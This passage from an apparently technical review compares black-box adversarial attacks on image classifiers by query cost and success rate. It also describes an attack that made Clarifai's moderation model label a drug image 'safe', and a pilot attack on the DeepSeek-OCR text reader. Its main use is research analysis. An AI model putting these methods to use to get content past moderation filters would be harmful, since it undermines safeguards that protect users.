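AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 images using the same grid and resizing, so successful perturbations existed in that grid for the 12 images on which ZOO failed, though perhaps with more distortion. ZOO's failure to find a perturbation in a small grid, as with the bagel, is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

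### Comparisons with more equal conditions

The ZO-AdaMM experiments on Inception-v3 came closer to a fair test, because the researchers tuned the step size of each method. Coordinate descent needed only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many iterations to reach its first success as ZO-AdaMM and plain descent along random directions did. If every method used the same number of queries per iteration, as the later counts by Cai and colleagues suggest, the same ratio applies to queries. These attacks were untargeted, so the result might not hold for a hard targeted attack. Still, the result makes it very doubtful that random directions by themselves reduce the number of queries by a factor of 150.

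On small images, Bhagoji and colleagues compared their grouped coordinates with SPSA at almost equal numbers of queries. With 8,000 queries on MNIST, groups of eight coordinates succeeded in 98.4% of untargeted attacks. SPSA succeeded in 96.7% and caused twice the distortion. With 7,680 queries on CIFAR-10, the success rates were 99.0% for grouping and 88.0% for SPSA. SPSA's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were about half as large as those from grouping, so its steps may have been too short. Bhagoji and colleagues found that SPSA was much more sensitive than grouping to the step size and the difference interval.

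Grouping also changes every value in each step, and it did at least as well as random directions here. This fits the explanation that ZOO's main weakness was changing so few variables at a time.

SPSA took two to three times as long for the same number of queries, probably because each pair of its queries depends on the result of the previous pair. An attacker can send many coordinate queries at once. AutoZOOM has the same disadvantage as SPSA in its first phase, so its savings in time should be smaller than its savings in queries.

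### AutoZOOM on all the pixels

Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM's targeted attack on ImageNet without reducing the search space, and it did not succeed within 200,000 queries. That is about 14 times the average number of queries it needed with bilinear resizing.

The calculation above suggests a smaller penalty for attacking at full size. With Adam, AutoZOOM moves about 0.002 along the gradient per iteration in either space, so the grid helps mainly because the gradient is longer there. If the grid captures 20% of the squared pixel gradient, the gradient with respect to the grid values should be roughly three times as long as the pixel gradient. With a threefold penalty, the full-size attack would need around 40,000 queries, well within the budget.

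The calculation ignores curvature and the random part of each step, which is larger in the full space. But the discrepancy strengthens the suspicion that rounding at AutoZOOM's tiny difference interval caused the failure. NES also succeeded in the full space in Huang and Zhang's tests, so AutoZOOM's failure shows only that its own settings didn't work there.

### Beside other attacks

The table lists the untargeted results alongside those of NES, the bandit attack with tiles, and Square Attack (a random search). The averages cover only successful attacks, and the ZOO average covers only the 43 images mentioned above. The query limits for ZOO and AutoZOOM come from their targeted tests. Ilyas and colleagues ran the attacks on Inception-v3, with a fixed L2 limit. Javeri and colleagues ran those on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, or 13 brightness levels.

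| Attack | Target model | Norm | Query limit | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Inception-v3 | L2, minimised | 5,120,000 | 94% | 271,628 |
| AutoZOOM | Inception-v3 | L2, minimised | 200,000 | 100% | 1,695 |
| NES | Inception-v3 | L2, limited | 10,000 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandit | Inception-v3 | L2, limited | 10,000 | 84.5% | 1,858 |
| Bandit | ResNet-50 | L∞, limited | 1,000 | 87.1% | 252 |
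| Bandit | ViT-B/16 | L∞, limited | 1,000 | 76.5% | 320 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | L∞, limited | 1,000 | 99.5% | 134 |

AutoZOOM's average query count is in the same range as those of NES and the bandit attack on Inception-v3, and ZOO's is about a hundred times higher. A finer ranking would be unreliable because the tests differed. AutoZOOM has no fixed distortion limit, so its first success counts regardless of the perturbation's size, whereas NES and the bandit attack must stay within a fixed limit. AutoZOOM was also tested on 50 images, compared with 10,000 for the other two.

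The averages in the last three rows are much lower partly because of the limit of 1,000 queries, which no successful attack can exceed. The bandit attack's averages of 1,858 queries on Inception-v3 and 252 on ResNet-50 also come from tests with different norms, so the ratio between them doesn't measure the models' relative robustness.

Javeri and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 under the same conditions. With failures counted as 1,000 queries, the bandit attack averaged about 349 queries on ResNet-50 and 480 on ViT-B/16. The transformer was somewhat harder to attack, though Square Attack rarely failed on it. The measurements are from 2026, but ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and ViT-B/16 from 2020, so we can't infer from these results how many queries an attack on a current commercial model would need.

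Attacks on commercial services can take few queries when the task is easy. Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on Clarifai's filter for indecent images succeeded on 20 of 21 images, with about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image. In another test, Clarifai's moderation model labelled a picture of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After an attack that used 197 queries and changed no pixel value by more than 16 brightness levels, the model labelled the picture "safe" with a confidence of 0.67.

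A moderation model has only a few categories, and 21 hand-picked images can't give a reliable success rate. The attack also relied on detailed scores. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the scores of undefended networks to two decimals and kept the same settings, the success rate of their attacks fell to at most 28.0%.

### A text-recognition system without scores

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, applied random-direction estimates to DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns a picture of a document into text. It returns no scores, so the attacker needs a loss based on the text alone. If $M$ is the total length of the passages that two texts share in matching order, their similarity is

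$$\rho=\frac{2M}{\text{length of first text}+\text{length of second text}}.$$

Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Two texts of 100 characters that share 90 have a similarity of 0.9. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the similarity between the new output and the original transcription, while in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the output match a text they chose.

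In each of 20 iterations, the attack takes central differences along four Gaussian directions and then queries the updated image. With one query for the original page, that makes at most

$$1+20\times(2\times4+1)=181$$

queries. Sun and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the similarity fell to 0.05 or lower. None of the nine English pages in their pilot study met this criterion at an L∞ limit of eight brightness levels. The targeted attacks on Chinese pages didn't change the output at all.

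The attack did cause serious errors on demonstration pages that Sun and colleagues excluded from the evaluation. On one of them, the model began to repeat itself, and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The similarity fell to 0.057, just above the threshold, which means only about 1,000 characters still matched. Repetition lowers the similarity even if the model first transcribes the page perfectly, and with these two lengths the similarity could not have exceeded 0.44.

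The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image, as Sun and colleagues stress, but the accuracy of each step does. One of DeepSeek-OCR's views of a page has 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, or about 3.1 million values in three colour channels. On a smooth loss with that many variables, a gradient estimate from four directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.001 with the true gradient. Averaging all 80 directions in a run would raise this to only 0.005.

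The loss also isn't smooth, because the text stays the same until a change in the image is large enough to alter at least one character. Before every query, the pipeline also rounds the page to whole brightness levels and compresses it as a JPEG, which can erase a small change. If both queries in every pair return the same text, the estimated gradient is zero. Sun and colleagues therefore allowed difference intervals of up to four brightness levels.

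The Adam step size of 0.03 may also have been a problem. The first update, based on one noisy gradient estimate, moves every value by this amount, which is almost the entire permitted change of 0.031. Later steps can do little more than move values back toward their originals or past them toward the opposite limit.

Sun and colleagues call the study an incomplete pilot. They had not yet compared the attack with SPSA, random noise or ordinary JPEG compression, or measured how much the output varies across repeated submissions of the same page. A larger budget, a smaller step size or a low-resolution search might give a different result. So far, there is no evidence that 181 queries are enough for a reliable attack on such a system.
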